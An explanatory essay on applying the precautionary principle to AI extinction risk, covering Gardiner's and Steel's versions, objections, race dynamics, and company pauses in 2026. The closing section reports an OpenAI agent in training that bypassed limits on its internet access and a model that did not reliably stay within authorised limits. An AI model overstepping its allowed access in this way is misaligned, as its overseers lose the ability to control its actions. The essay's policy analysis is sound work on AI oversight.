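The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle based on the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between one option worth either 7 or 6 and another worth either 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore applies the rule only when four conditions hold.

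Steel words these conditions differently in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* and includes a requirement that the precaution be sure to prevent the catastrophe. The table compares two precautions against AI, with Steel's requirement in the last row.

| Condition | Pause of a few weeks | Permanent worldwide ban |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities | Met | Met |
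| People care little about what they would give up | Mostly met | Not met for many people |
| Going ahead could have an unacceptable outcome | Met | Met |
| That outcome is a realistic possibility | Probably met | Probably met |
| The precaution is sure to prevent it | Not met | Met only if everybody obeys |

Gardiner's first condition is easy to judge, since published estimates of AI doom run from under 0.01% to 99.9%. Whether extinction is realistic is more controversial. Vermeer's team at RAND started out sceptical, but when the median AI researcher gives a 5% or 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, it is hard to dismiss the danger as fantasy. The other conditions are harder to apply. A short pause has few drawbacks but guarantees little. A permanent ban might protect people better, but it could deprive the sick and the old of treatments they need. Steel thinks Gardiner's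 conditions describe an easy case, because any sensible person would take a precaution that had almost no drawbacks and was certain to work. The conditions don't settle the question for AI, because it is not an easy case.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's principle fails to capture people's intuitions even in its central cases. It favors a collection of practices from navigation that cannot be ranked from weak to strong. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. The first is that pessimism is sensible when the probabilities are unknown, and the second is that worse outcomes deserve extra weight whether or not the probabilities are known. Better estimates of AI's danger would weaken only the first reason.

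Steel proposes a principle with three parts, which gives more definite advice:

1. Uncertainty must not be a reason for doing nothing about a serious threat. Anyone who opposes all rules for AI until scientists prove that it could kill everyone violates this.
2. Each application must specify a harm, a level of evidence and a precaution. For AI, the rule might be that if experts can describe a credible route to extinction, and tests show that a model has some of the necessary abilities, its maker must hold it back until outsiders have examined it.
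3. The precaution must be proportionate. The same rule must not also forbid the precaution, and among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer the cheaper ones.

A rule against anything that might cause extinction fails the third part of Steel's principle, because a ban on AI might also cause extinction, for instance by driving development into secret military programmes. The rule about outside examination does better, because nobody has comparable evidence that a few weeks of checking would endanger humanity. The principle therefore supports moderate precautions now and would support stronger ones if the evidence of danger grew.

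Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* objects that Steel leaves words such as "catastrophe" and "irreversible" vague. This vagueness matters less for AI than for most technologies, because extinction is clearly both. The review's more serious objection is that if cautious scientists report to cautious regulators who then apply a cautious rule, they may count the same harm two or three times. An agency would do this if it took a pessimistic estimate of AI's danger, added a safety margin and then planned for the worst case. It would do better to use the most accurate estimate available and add its caution once, openly.

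### Objections to precaution

Precaution can also harm people. Cass Sunstein argues that a strict precautionary principle is paralysing because regulations create risks of their own, so the principle would forbid them too. After the maker of the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield withdrew it, children in other countries kept dying of rotavirus. Defenders usually reply that only severe dangers should trigger the principle, and that the risks of acting and of waiting are seldom equal. Some add that a government's duty not to harm people is stronger than its duty to help them. Steel rejects this argument because regulating is also a government action and may kill people.

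Someone who wants a pause has to compare the people it might save with those it might kill. For a short pause, the comparison is fairly favourable. If AI would add ten years to each life, a two-week pause would save more years of life than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 17,000. A pause that only postponed the danger would not lower the risk by even that much.

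Weak evidence may call for research instead of restriction. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that further study can be the precaution that Steel's principle recommends. Study alone makes sense for models too weak to do great damage. But if companies keep releasing stronger models, study doesn't reduce the risk in the meantime, and the tests themselves can be dangerous.

A company may also doubt that its own restraint would achieve anything. Häggström writes that AI companies are motivated partly by the thought that someone else will do it anyway, and partly by the belief that humanity will be safer if their own company gets there first. People who reason this way can create the race they say forces them to continue. By Häggström's account, distrust of DeepMind helped to bring about OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI.

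How much one company's restraint helps depends on why AI is dangerous. If every advanced system would fail for the same reason, a company that stops only delays the disaster until a rival catches up. If each release carries its own risk, one fewer release lowers the total risk whatever rivals do. Saunders accepts that racing might sometimes be justified, but he would require a company to check that its rivals are close, compare the harm of their winning with the danger of racing, try negotiation, and write down in advance when it would stop. He says that if he had joined the American atomic bomb project to beat Hitler, he would have wanted to stop once Hitler was no longer likely to build a bomb.

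Governments can bind all the companies in their territory. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states are already obliged to do so, because the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and states must protect the right to life. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. Even a clear duty would do little without enforcement, but if a rule applied to every company, none could justify going ahead by saying that a rival would otherwise do so.

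### The pauses of 2026

The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* treats precaution as a matter of degree, and AI companies have recently adopted it to different degrees. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused for two weeks part of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

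On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training bypassed the limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that the company then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

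These pauses followed real incidents, much as the suspension of RotaShield followed reports of sick infants. Nobody has shown that these models could cause human extinction, so the pauses are better described as ordinary corrections of a hacking problem than as precautions against extinction. They also show that restraint is possible despite competition. But public authorities suspended RotaShield, whereas OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and will decide when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

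Companies can also restrict a model instead of withholding it. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the highest level on its scale, and planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). Saunders recalls that the first draft of that scale did not say whether OpenAI would release a Critical model. He and several colleagues argued that it should not unless it could first reduce the risk, and the company agreed. A restricted release can meet that commitment only if the restrictions work.

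In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Outside evaluators could tell the public about dangers that a company would prefer not to disclose. But unless they can also stop a release, they will have less power over AI than a medicines regulator has over a vaccine.
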